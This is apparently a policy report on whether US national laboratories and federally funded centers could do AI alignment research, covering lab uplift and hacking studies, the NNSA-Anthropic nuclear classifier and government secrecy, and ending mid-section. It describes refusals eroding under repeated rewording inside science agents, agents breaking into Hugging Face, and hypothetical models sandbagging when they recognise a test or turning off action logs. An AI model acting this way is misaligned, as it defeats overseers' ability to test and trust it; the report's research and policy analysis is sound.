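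Open groups also need to know which problems to work on. If a new kind of deception appears first in a secret model, open groups will not look for a way to detect it unless the cleared team can describe it or reproduce it in an open model. The UK institute's published study of Mythos 5 is an example of the information they would need.

Resolution hopes to do both parts of the work in one place. It plans to publish quickly and by default, after checking that the results would not help someone do harm. It also plans to spend enough on security that companies will trust it with their best models. Its founders acknowledge that this may not be enough, because a company might be unable to share a model if others also have a say in who gets access.

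## What safety work the centers have done so far

Researchers at the centers have published a modest amount of work on AI safety since 2024. Most of it is about whether a model can help someone do harm, and some is about whether an attacker can make an AI system fail. Very little is about whether people can trust a model's own aims and behavior.

### The biology experiment at Los Alamos

In July 2024, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) announced a project with OpenAI to measure how much GPT-4o, a multimodal model, helps people with hands-on laboratory work. Earlier tests had found that GPT-4 gave mild help with information that could lead to a biological threat, but those tests used only written tasks. Growing a microbe also takes practical skill, such as noticing that a culture has gone wrong. The laboratory planned to have experts carry out and troubleshoot a harmless procedure.

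*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports that early volunteers found the video and voice features distracting and mostly relied on text. The model also invented details of the equipment and frequently told people to press a red button that did not exist. The team then switched to ChatGPT o1 with its "deep research" mode, which searches the web at length before answering, and recruited novices.

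Ten laboratory employees with no experience in biology benchwork took part. The researchers randomly assigned five to use the internet alone and five to use the internet and o1. Each participant had to put a ring of DNA into *E. coli* bacteria, grow the bacteria and get them to make proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. The procedure took three days, and anyone who failed could try again. The work was safe for beginners but required some of the skills needed to make something dangerous. The team then looked for proinsulin with a mass spectrometer, an instrument that identifies molecules by their mass.

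| Result | Internet only | Internet and ChatGPT o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed day one at the first attempt | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Passed day two at the first attempt | 1 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished all three days at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Made proinsulin that the instrument detected | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The ChatGPT group did better on every measure, but ten people are too few to show that the model was the reason. The largest difference was in finishing on the first attempt, which three people with o1 and one without it did. If o1 made no difference, at least three of those four would be in its group by chance about a quarter of the time.

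The team acknowledges other weaknesses in the experiment. A biologist helped participants who got stuck, for instance with the wording of another prompt, so some of those who finished might have failed without that help. The procedure was also too easy. "Uplift," the improvement a person gets from using a model, is easiest to measure when almost nobody in the comparison group can do the task. Three of the five people without o1 finished, which left the model little room to help. Some users complained that o1's long answers slowed them down.

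Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that the results are consistent with uplift, and that researchers should spend less effort on statistical significance and more on recording where and how a model helps. They noticed, for example, that novices often went wrong when the model described the equipment. A developer might therefore hinder an untrained attacker by having the model refuse to explain how to operate common laboratory machines, although this would also hinder students.

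Such experiments are too slow to repeat for every new model. The Los Alamos paper came out 17 months after the project's announcement, and by then OpenAI had released GPT-5. The team proposes running a few large experiments, finding the exact steps where AI makes a difference, and turning those steps into automated tests that developers could run on each new model.

The laboratory claimed much more in its public summary than the team established in its paper five months later. The summary, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), presents the findings as showing "ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors." It also describes participants learning to make and purify insulin, when they made its precursor and did not purify it.

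A much larger trial has since had a similarly unclear result. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the research group activesite gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a set of tasks. Half used only the internet, and half also used mid-2025 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The models gave no statistically significant advantage in completing the core tasks needed to make a virus from scratch, though people who used them did better at 16 of the 17 steps. Models improved a good deal between o1 and mid-2025, so neither trial is a reliable guide to the strongest models of late 2026.

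OpenAI provided the models and technical advice for the Los Alamos experiment. The Los Alamos team paid for it through Laboratory Directed Research and Development, a program that lets a laboratory spend some of its budget on research its own scientists propose. A laboratory's management can therefore start safety research without a request from a federal agency, at least on the scale of this experiment, which involved ten volunteers and bacteria. The same program could fund a small alignment study if a scientist proposed one and the laboratory's managers approved it.

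Los Alamos's other work with OpenAI is harder to judge. In January 2025, the lab said its earlier projects had improved AI safety and assessed o1's reasoning, but it gave no details. Assessing reasoning is a test of what a model can do.

### Tests of hacking skill at MITRE and RAND

MITRE began work in the spring of 2024 on a set of tests called OCCULT, which measure how well AI models could carry out cyber attacks. Most existing tests covered a single skill or came from capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. Real attackers also have to steal passwords, move from one computer to the next and try to avoid attracting attention.

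*OCCULT* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025) describes three trial benchmarks. One consists of multiple-choice questions about the methods of real attackers. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, was the first in the team's tests to answer over 90 percent of them correctly. In other tests, models acted as attackers inside CyberLayer, MITRE's simulated computer network. Recent models in Meta's Llama family and Mistral's Mixtral family did markedly better there than older ones.

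The multiple-choice result shows that a model can answer many questions about hacking, but not that it can hack. CyberLayer gives better evidence of that ability because a model has to enter commands and respond to the output, as it would on a real machine. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE* (2025), the simulation returns the same output as a real network. The team can see how a model changes its approach after a failure and how visible its activity would be to defenders.

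In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team reported an attack using LameHug, malicious software that it linked to a Russian hacking group. The program sent plain-language descriptions of tasks to an AI model over the internet, and the model wrote the commands, so the program contained no ready-made attack code for antivirus tools to find. Gianpaolo Russo of MITRE told Infosecurity Magazine that his team had already built a nearly identical prototype. He called LameHug "fairly primitive" because people had scripted the whole operation and the AI only filled in low-level steps.

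None of this required classified models. MITRE ran models that outside researchers can download, published its results and plans to share its tools, so a university could check or extend the work. OCCULT grew out of about a decade of MITRE's internal research on automated hacking. MITRE appears to have chosen the subject without a sponsor's order, so OCCULT may not count as work by one of its federally funded centers.

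RAND researchers compared people who had AI help with AI agents working almost alone. In the first study, novices and more technical users had eight hours to try capture-the-flag challenges with the help of chatbots based on the best models of August 2025. AI help made no statistically significant difference, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models.

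The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them together cost less than $20. The researchers wrote prompts that showed no meaningful knowledge of hacking and stepped in only when a program hung. Part of the improvement came from newer models and part probably from letting the model run commands without waiting for a person to type them, but the researchers did not measure the two effects separately. A test of how well people work with a chatbot can miss much of the danger once an agent can hack without them.

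Capture-the-flag challenges have no defenders trying to detect and stop the intruder, so they probably overstate what the agent could do to a well-run company. Sperisen and colleagues recommend tests with active defenders, though these cost more and their results depend on the defenders' skill. The researchers also point out that the same AI tools may help defenders, which a test of attacks alone cannot measure.

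In one of the RAND tests, a model found that a different model had already made progress against the target, and it used that progress to save time. RAND's lesson was that defenders should assume an AI attacker will exploit whatever an earlier intruder left behind. An alignment researcher would also want to know whether the model recognized that it was taking a shortcut and whether it would have told the user in its report. Evaluators need to know this too, because a model that uses leftovers from an earlier test may get credit for a skill it lacks.

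### Attacks on AI systems

MITRE also maintains ATLAS, a free public catalogue of the methods that attackers use against AI systems. It is modeled on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of ordinary hacking methods, and sorts entries by the stage of an attack. The methods include tampering with training data, hiding instructions in text that a chatbot will read, and querying a model many times to copy it. Some entries describe real incidents. A company about to release a chatbot can check its defenses against each method in the catalogue.

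MITRE's ATLAS catalogue covers attacks on AI systems, so it is of little use when a system fails without an attacker, such as when an agent deletes a customer's files because that was the quickest way to free up disk space. MITRE's work on AI assurance does cover such failures, but mostly in ordinary products.

Several national laboratories also study attacks on AI. Oak Ridge opened a Center for AI Security Research in 2023. The Department of Energy's cybersecurity office launched the AI-FORTS program in 2024 to protect energy systems from attacks that use AI, strengthen cyber defense with AI, and protect the AI that energy companies install. ExecutiveGov reports that Sandia leads four of the program's projects.

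In one Sandia project, Scaled Testing for AI Systems (STAISYS), researchers build a working imitation of energy equipment and its control network, connect an AI system to it, and observe how the system performs in normal conditions and under attack. For example, they might feed false sensor readings to an AI system that manages a substation and see whether it cuts power to a neighborhood. In April 2026, Lawrence Livermore and the same Energy office introduced the Mjölnir AI Testbed, which exposes models meant for the energy industry to hostile inputs to judge their security and reliability.

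ExecutiveGov describes what these facilities are for but gives no test results. It does give results for another Sandia project in the same program, which uses AI to detect attacks on the power grid. The Department of Energy reported that this system located threats with 95 percent accuracy and cut data preparation time from about two months to a few hours. The project is a good use of AI for security, but its results don't measure whether the AI itself is safe. A count of projects or spending under "AI security" would include both the facilities and the grid project.

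An imitation power grid could be used for alignment research with little change. The government lists an agent operating physical machinery without permission as one example of a control incident. Sandia's researchers could give an agent a routine task on the imitation grid, with no attack under way, and see whether it exceeded its permissions to finish faster. The expensive part, a realistic grid that can be damaged without harm, would already exist.

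### Whether safe behavior lasts inside a science agent

National laboratory scientists increasingly use AI models through agents that can search databases, run chemistry software and take many steps toward an answer. The harness, meaning the software and instructions around the model, leaves the model's weights unchanged, but a model that refuses dangerous requests on its own may not refuse them inside an agent.

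In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) tested this assumption on four OpenAI models, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6-Luna, and five published science agents, one of which, CACTUS, came from Pacific Northwest. They collected 50 requests for ways to make a chemical more harmful and gave each one to every model, first alone and then inside every agent. They made each request plainly, in two disguised forms, and with a program that reworded it after each refusal. They asked the plain and disguised forms three times each and counted the request as a failure if any answer was harmful.

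When asked plainly, GPT-5.2 gave harmful help on one of the 50 requests by itself and on 36 of them inside the worst of the five agents. In some other agents it behaved almost exactly as it did by itself. GPT-6-Luna, the newest model, was no worse inside any agent when asked plainly. Persistent rewording was more effective at getting harmful help. GPT-5.5 gave harmful help on 2 percent of requests by itself and on 38 to 60 percent inside the agents, and GPT-6-Luna went from 2 percent to between 8 and 30 percent. A few combinations of model and agent were safer than the model alone.

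An AI model, GPT-5.5, graded all the answers, and no chemist checked whether the harmful ones would have worked. The figures therefore measure a model's willingness to help better than they measure the danger. The team ran the persistent attack only once because of its cost. The team also does not know which part of a harness weakens the refusals, since an agent differs from a plain chatbot in its instructions, its tools and the number of times it calls the model.

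Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to alignment research. It studies misuse, since the requests come from a person who wants to do harm, but it also shows that a model's trained refusals can disappear when its surroundings change. The result resembles Geoffrey Irving's story of the model that wrote racist poems after it had learned to avoid racist statements, except that nobody retrained the model in this case. The experiment does not cover deception or hidden aims, and a model that complies more often inside an agent may simply be confused about what it is helping with.

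The work has only a weak connection to a national laboratory. Benjamin Erichson, one of the three researchers, holds posts at Berkeley Lab and at the International Computer Science Institute, which is not a federally funded center. DSO National Laboratories, a defense research organization in Singapore, supported him, and the Department of Energy supplied computing. No American sponsor seems to have asked for the work. It required no classified information, and a university group with enough money for the queries could have done it.

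The findings still matter to the laboratories because they are building their own science agents. Lee and colleagues recommend retesting an agent's safety whenever its developers change the model, instructions or tools. Genesis Agent Skills, the Department of Energy's free safety and monitoring guidance for AI coding tools, changes the instructions. By that reasoning, a laboratory that installs it should check that the coding tool still refuses the requests it refused before. ExecutiveGov reports that the package also covers systems made up of several agents, and that its writers belong to ModCon, a Genesis Mission project that links the laboratories with industry and universities.

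Argonne, near Chicago, has worked on evaluating models as research assistants. *EAIRA* (2025) describes its methods. Argonne's researchers intend to make the evaluations harder as models improve, and to work with other national laboratories and NIST on consistent safety benchmarks. The existing work mostly tests whether an assistant is good at science, including whether its answers are correct. Wrong answers matter to a scientist whatever their cause, but a benchmark that only marks answers right or wrong would not distinguish a model's mistakes from deliberate deception.

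### RAND's work on loss of control and who pays for it

RAND has published on loss of control, the subject closest to the concerns of alignment researchers. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) conclude that governments have no shared definition of the problem, no agreed warning signs and no threshold for triggering an emergency response. The 61-page report analyzes policy and includes no tests of models.

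Somani and colleagues also identify weaknesses in detection. It depends on tests before release and monitoring by the developers, with little checking by outsiders, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. Firewalls and malware detection are necessary, but they may come too late if a system has already gained control of significant resources. The report recommends practice drills, protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, and "safety cases," which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to use. It also calls for developers, outside researchers and government AI safety institutes to prioritize alignment research. A national laboratory could use the report to decide what to study, but it would still have to do the experiments.

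RAND's federally funded centers may have had no part in this work. RAND's main AI group, the Center on AI, Security, and Technology, is not on the government's register of FFRDCs, and RAND says donors support much of the center's research, which its own staff initiate. The center's research areas include AI policy, computing, energy, the security of frontier models and biological risks from AI. It also runs Canary, an initiative with the nonprofit METR on biosecurity and evaluating the risks of frontier AI. Alignment is not among the center's listed research areas, though METR does some alignment work.

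Some of the donors are people and foundations that worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a gift of $10.5 million in October 2023, to spend at the discretion of RAND's president, Jason Matheny. He divided it among a training program in technology policy, RAND's graduate school, a new center for China studies and a research fund on emerging technology. Open Philanthropy also gave $6 million that Matheny assigned to the Technology and Security Policy Center, one of two groups that the present AI center grew out of. In fiscal year 2025, RAND's donors of at least $100,000 included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on AI risk, and a fund that gave on the recommendation of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

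RAND reports its revenue by source but not by subject, so its accounts do not show how much of its AI work is federally funded. Contributions and foundation grants made up about 19 percent of its revenue that year. The Army, the Air Force, the Department of Homeland Security, and the defense secretary's office with other national security agencies supplied about 52 percent. Agencies like these sponsor RAND's FFRDCs and may well buy some AI research too. The studies of loss of control and hacking both fit the interests of the donor-supported center, but that alone does not establish who paid for them.

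RAND, which runs FFRDCs, has studied loss of control and can hire people to do that research. This could encourage people who want the centers to do alignment research. But if donors paid for RAND's work, it would be an example of a different arrangement, in which an independent group works alongside a cleared center and has the same employer but a different sponsor. That group would not have the center's special access to government data.

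### The balance of the public work

The table lists the projects described above by what they study. "Security" covers both helping someone do harm and being open to attack.

| Center or parent | Project | Who paid or sponsored | Main subject | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | Biology experiment with ChatGPT o1 | Laboratory's discretionary funds; OpenAI supplied the models | Security: help with harm | Yes |
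| Los Alamos | Assessment of o1's reasoning | Not established | What the model can do | A report on o1-preview in 2024 |
| MITRE | OCCULT hacking tests | Apparently MITRE's own research | Security: help with harm | Yes |
| MITRE | ATLAS catalogue | Not established | Security: attacks on AI | Yes, as a catalogue |
| Sandia | STAISYS | Energy | Security: attacks on AI, and reliability | None found |
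| Lawrence Livermore | Mjölnir AI Testbed | Energy | Security: attacks on AI, and reliability | None found |
| Berkeley Lab (one of three researchers) | Refusals inside science agents | Support from DSO in Singapore; computing from Energy | Help with harm, and whether trained behavior lasts | Yes |
| Pacific Northwest and Berkeley Lab | Safety guidance in Genesis Agent Skills | Energy | Careful use of agents | Guidance, no experiments |
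| Argonne | *EAIRA* | Not established | Accuracy in science; safety benchmarks planned | Yes |
| RAND (unit not established) | Hacking by AI agents | Not established | Security: help with harm | Yes |
| RAND (unit not established) | Loss of control | Not established | Emergency policy | Yes, no experiments |

Six of the eleven projects are clearly security work, and the study of science agents partly is. None of the projects examines a model's internals to explain its behavior or tests whether a model hides its aims. The projects closest to such work are the study of science agents, in which a center took part through a single researcher, and RAND's policy report, which may not come from an FFRDC.

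This evidence supports the security-only view as a description of what the centers do, but it is weaker support for the claim that they could not do anything else. In 2024 the government gave the Department of Energy deadlines for weapons tests and none for alignment research, and the laboratories' work roughly followed those instructions. But people who propose giving the centers a large alignment program have no comparable past work to cite. Los Alamos had the good biologists needed to test a model's help with a biology procedure, but its paper is not evidence of how well the laboratory would do at interpretability.

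The list is also incomplete. National laboratory scientists often publish with university colleagues, and public archives sort scientific papers by topic, not by employer, so a search for Livermore may miss a paper on the inner workings of language models that a Livermore physicist co-wrote. MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute, which both work on AI and security for the Department of Defense, are missing from the table, but that is not evidence that they have done no alignment research. Recent projects may be missing too, since the Los Alamos experiment took 17 months to be published.

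Classified work is the largest gap in this account. It almost certainly includes enough security testing to make that an even larger share of the centers' safety work. NNSA's classifier for dangerous nuclear questions is a rare case in which part of such work became public. The classified work could also include alignment research. Cleared staff at Los Alamos have had o3 on a classified computer since 2025. If they found that it deliberately gave poor answers to questions about weapons, they could not publish the finding, because it might reveal how they test models and what the correct answers are.

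A large secret program would probably leave some public traces. Weapons scientists publish numerical methods that they also use on warheads, and alignment researchers at a weapons laboratory could likewise publish a method after testing it on Llama. They would have good reason to, since outside criticism would improve the method and papers would help them recruit. Job advertisements and budget requests might also mention the subject. Three or four people working on one classified model could easily leave no public trace, so the lack of papers is better evidence against a large program than against a small one.

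## Whether results can leave the classified side

If staff at Los Alamos found that o3 was deliberately giving poor answers about weapons, they could help researchers elsewhere only by writing a version of the finding that contained no secrets and getting permission to release it. NNSA has done something similar at least once. In the best documented case of safety work leaving the classified side, Anthropic announced a filter in August 2025 for conversations about building nuclear weapons, which it had developed with NNSA after a year of classified tests.

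### How NNSA and Anthropic built the filter

NNSA staff began red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet to find out whether people could misuse the models to develop weapons. They worked in a top secret environment, and Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in one, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*.

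NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators rather than the testers' findings. The indicators are signs that a conversation is about developing nuclear weapons and not about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic says that NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed the company's team to use it. NNSA therefore did not have to declassify a test report. It could leave the secrets out of the new document because an indicator can describe what a weapon builder might ask without including the answer. For example, one indicator might be a user who moves from asking how a power reactor works to asking how to remove its fuel without inspectors noticing.

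Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts text into categories, as a spam filter sorts email. NNSA could not show Anthropic its classified material, and Anthropic had to protect its customers' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented conversations. NNSA supplied some example prompts, and Anthropic generated hundreds more from them, some concerning and some benign. Anthropic ran these through the classifier, NNSA checked the labels, and Anthropic adjusted the system and repeated the process.

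The company then ran the classifier on a percentage of real Claude conversations. It also promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar filters. The list itself has gone to Anthropic and perhaps to other companies, while the public received a description of the work and a few figures.

### What the test figures show

In the test with invented prompts, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the concerning ones and raised no false alarms. It labeled 96.2 percent of all the prompts correctly. Anthropic did not say how many of the prompts were concerning, but a reader can work it out. Since there were no false alarms, every error was a concerning prompt that the classifier missed. If *p* is the share of prompts that were concerning, the errors were 5.2 percent of *p*, and they were also 3.8 percent of the whole set:

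0.052 × *p* = 0.038, so *p* ≈ 0.73

About 73 percent of the test prompts were concerning (71 to 75 percent, allowing for rounding), whereas almost all real conversations are harmless. The classifier's accuracy depends on this mix, and it would have scored 97.4 percent on a set that was half concerning and half benign.

The small number of benign prompts matters more for false alarms. Anthropic gives the total only as "hundreds," so suppose there were 300, of which about 80 were benign. The classifier flagged none of them. But a classifier that wrongly flags 3.7 percent of benign prompts would also flag none of 80 about one time in 20 (0.963^80 ≈ 0.05). A test of this size therefore cannot rule out a false alarm rate as high as 3.7 percent with 95 percent confidence.

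That false-alarm rate would be a serious problem if real misuse is rare. If 100,000 conversations about nuclear subjects included 100 real attempts to get help with a weapon, the classifier would catch about 95 of the attempts and also flag nearly 3,700 harmless conversations, so a reviewer would find about one real case in every 40 flags. The true rate may be much lower, but Anthropic would have needed about 3,000 benign prompts without a false alarm to show that it was below 0.1 percent. Anthropic could easily have added thousands of questions about reactor coursework or radiation treatment, which contain nothing classified, so secrecy doesn't explain why the test was so small.

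Anthropic took the test to suggest that the classifier would not flag legitimate discussions. But in the same announcement, it reported that when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic also has an AI system summarize several flagged conversations together, and this step correctly identified them as harmless. A second check makes a fairly high false alarm rate tolerable, as it does in medical screening. It could also clear a real case by mistake, and Anthropic has not published figures for either kind of error in real use.

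The 94.8 percent figure shows only how well the classifier recognizes what NNSA had already thought of, because NNSA supplied both the indicators behind the classifier and the examples behind the test prompts. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reports that Anthropic used the synthetic prompts to train and test the classifier. If it used the same prompts for both, the figure is probably too high.

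Anthropic has one piece of evidence that the classifier works that does not depend on NNSA's examples. Some of its own red teamers, who did not know the classifier was running, sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts, and the classifier flagged them. This is encouraging, though a real weapons program would try harder to disguise its intent.

### Whether the filter was needed

Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in nuclear safety, is the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. She considers the filter "security theater," according to the institute. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, it has none to reveal and the filter is moot.

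In announcing the filter, Anthropic argued that the same physics serves both reactors and weapons, and that developers need to watch for dangerous technical knowledge as models become more capable. A model that has never seen a secret might still work one out from published physics. This is more likely with today's models than with those of 2025, so Khlaaf's objection is weaker now, even if it was right when she made it. Anthropic can also use the filter to see who is trying to get help with a weapon, even when Claude has no useful help to give, and her objection does not affect that use.

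The red-teaming results would do much to settle the dispute. Khlaaf was right about the Claude of that period if NNSA's testers spent a year getting nothing beyond what a good public library holds, and wrong if the model corrected a mistake in a weapon design. Neither NNSA nor Anthropic has published the findings, although Anthropic told Axios in 2024 that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organizations so they could run their own tests.

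Even a one-sentence verdict could reveal sensitive information. If NNSA announced that a model on public sale had given correct weapons information, it would tell everyone where to find that information. It could safely announce that a model had given none, but its silence about the next model would then suggest that the next one had. An agency that wants to keep bad results secret therefore has a reason to withhold good ones too.

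### CAISI stops publishing

CAISI, the government's own testing office, used to publish some of its results, including evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. In June, a week after Executive Order 14409 created a classified process for measuring hacking ability, the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (relayed in Hsiao 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

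Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a letter released on June 26 (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He supported a role for the National Security Agency and asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible." He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products.

Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that CAISI had still not resumed them and that the White House had not answered specific questions about the office.

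### The confidential testing framework

The White House has also withheld the rules for its voluntary tests of models before release. The executive order classifies the benchmark but not the framework that explains how companies take part. On August 3, an official told reporters that the framework was finished and unclassified, but this did not mean the administration was "going to broadcast them to everyone."

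The administration planned to share the details of its AI framework only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports some of those details from people who attended briefings. They said the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term, and excludes open models, which anyone can download. During the review, the government must keep a model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log their access.

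Outsiders may not learn that a review took place. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or say whether they took part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, volunteered that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and called the process "productive."

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works against authoritarian government, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued four agencies on September 1. It did not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the group wants frontier models rigorously tested but objects to the government choosing which ones to approve under rules that nobody else can read.

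In September the group and the agencies agreed on a narrower request. On October 30 the government refused all of it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the letter, in which the government listed 30 records with a total of 60 pages:

| Records | Pages | Dates (2026) | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the voluntary framework | 7 | July 31 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; internal deliberations and legal advice |
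| Draft of an executive order on AI security, which the government cites on its legal authority | 7 | May 24 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" may use a covered model early | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

The national security exemption protects only information that the government has properly classified. If the framework was unclassified in August, as the official said, the exemption can apply only if the government classified at least part of it afterward. The government also argued that the names of the trusted partners come from companies' confidential customer lists. An outside researcher therefore can't find out whether a national laboratory or any other center is among them.

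As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal. Congress may get the framework first, because the act's exemptions do not allow agencies to withhold records from Congress. Lau and colleagues report that the Democratic majorities taking over in January 2027 plan to investigate AI companies and the administration. A committee that obtained the framework might still keep it confidential.

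In its most recent step, the administration met on December 3 with the companies that had signed its voluntary AI accord. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of the year and to announce a process for monitoring their models' alignment in critical areas, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). CNA's summary mentions no commitment to publish the auditors' findings.

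The government decided not to publish, and none of this shows that it was unable to separate secret material from the rest. The administration had already shown companies the seven-page framework, and anyone can download the DeepSeek models that CAISI tested. NNSA had a practical reason to write something it could share, because the filter had to run on Anthropic's computers and the company's staff needed the indicators to build it. The companies in the new framework already have the information they need, so no participant is pressing for a public version.

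### Whether the method would work for alignment

A cleared team that studied deception in a secret model could also write a list of warning signs. The list might include a model asking whether it is being tested, turning off the logs of its actions, or doing worse on a subject whenever the questions look like an exam. Companies could build filters from the list and run them on their own AI agents without learning which secret model it came from. This part of NNSA's method would carry over fairly well.

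The details of a particular finding are harder to release. Suppose the team discovers that a secret model gives wrong answers about weapons whenever a prompt has the layout that government testers use. Publishing this would reveal that layout and show a spy with a stolen copy of the model how to phrase questions to get correct answers. It might also give clues about how the developer trained the model. NNSA could leave weapon designs out of its list because it was describing the people who might want them. Here the model's behavior is both the secret and the finding, so leaving out the secret gives the team much less to write about.

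Findings about a model's internals would probably be the most sensitive. A researcher who reports which of a model's internal numbers change when it lies has to say where those numbers are, which reveals some of the model's design. Someone who had stolen the weights could use the same information to switch off a safeguard.

NNSA and Anthropic could check their filter with invented prompts because they agreed on the correct label for each one. Tests for deception lack such labels, because a model's wrong answer may be an honest mistake. Researchers can get labels by planting a known behavior in a model, but then they are checking their method on a different model from the one they are worried about.

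A list of warning signs for deception would also go out of date faster than a list of nuclear indicators, because the physics of nuclear weapons stays the same while a new model may hide its aims in a new way. NNSA tested Claude for about a year before it shared its indicators. Companies now release new frontier models every few weeks or months, so a review that took that long would often describe a model no longer in use.

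A center might also need permission from more than one party. The Department of Energy alone decides what counts as Restricted Data, so NNSA could write its list without another agency's agreement. Releasing results about a secret commercial model would involve the sponsor, the agency that classified the model and the company that owns it. Before the framework's details emerged, Axios reported that it would probably include rules on intellectual property and nondisclosure. A center that helped with the tests could have government approval to publish but still be bound by its promises to the company.

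Companies have published detailed accounts of bad behavior by their models without giving the models away. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and within about six weeks OpenAI released a 37-page technical report. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis, reconstructed from about 1,300 records of the agents' work. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) contrasts this with the government's secrecy, and argues that researchers trying to prevent a repeat cannot know whether the government tests for the problem.

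The Hugging Face reports show that a full account of what a model did need not reveal how to build it. So does the UK AI Security Institute's study of the supply-chain attack by Mythos 5, which came from a government body with close ties to intelligence agencies. The objection to releasing alignment findings is therefore strong for the exact prompts that trigger a behavior and for a model's internals, but fairly weak for a description of the behavior. Classified work differs mainly in who decides what to publish. OpenAI owned the secrets in its report and could publish when it chose, but it would have needed the government's permission if the model had been classified.

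### What could be released

If a cleared team found that a secret model deliberately underperforms on weapons questions when it recognizes a test, the team could release its methods, its summary scores, or the results of a similar experiment on an open model.

The team could publish its methods, explaining that it asked the same questions twice, once as an exam and once as an ordinary request, and how it decided whether any difference was too large to be chance. Other researchers could then use the procedure on their own models and point out mistakes in it, but they would not learn whether it had found anything in the secret model. A paper without results also gives readers little reason to choose its test over others. The team would have to withhold some of its questions too, because AI companies train models on text from the web, which could include the paper.

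Readers would learn from summary scores that the problem was real. For example, the team might report that the model answered 80 percent of the questions correctly in the ordinary version and 55 percent in the exam version. But nobody outside could check the figures or see how the model approached the questions.

Sayash Kapoor, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, described a related problem to the Associated Press. An AI agent may make a serious mistake while booking the right flight and still pass a test that checks only the booking. Only someone who reads every step the agent took would notice the mistake. For alignment researchers, the steps matter more than the score because they show whether the agent knew it was breaking a rule.

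Scores are also easy to misread. Axios corrected its story on the nuclear classifier because it had described the 5.2 percent of concerning prompts that the classifier missed as false alarms. A team could prevent some of these mistakes by publishing the number of test cases, how many were of each type, and the rate of each kind of error. Anthropic published enough for readers to work out the mix of its prompts but not the total, which would have shown how strong the evidence was for its claim of no false alarms. Such details rarely reveal anything secret. An exception is a score that the government compares with a classified threshold. If it published several models' scores and said which models were covered, readers could estimate the threshold.

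An experiment on an open model would give outside researchers the most to work with. The team could train a model such as Llama to underperform on high school chemistry when it recognizes an exam, then publish the altered model, the training data and the code. Other researchers could repeat the experiment and test new ways of detecting the behavior. CAISI's DeepSeek reports show that a government office can publish evaluations of open models, which the White House framework does not cover.

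The drawback is a weaker connection to the original finding. Behavior that researchers plant may be easier to detect than behavior a model picked up in ordinary training, so a method that works on the altered Llama could fail on the secret model. The extra experiment would also take time, and a sponsor that wanted only a test result might not pay for it.

The team could recover part of this loss by adding a sentence to the published paper saying that it had seen similar behavior in a more capable model it could not name. The sentence would reveal little about the model, and open researchers would learn that the problem was worth their time. Without it, readers could not tell the paper from the many experiments in which researchers plant a behavior nobody has yet seen in a real system. A classification reviewer would still have to approve the sentence, and the developer might object because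 readers could guess which company's model it was.

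## Whether the centers have the mandate, money, staff and computers for alignment research

Someone has to approve and fund a project before a cleared team can release anything about a model's aims. Sponsors assign most of the centers' work, under rules meant to stop the centers from expanding into new fields.

### How work gets into a center

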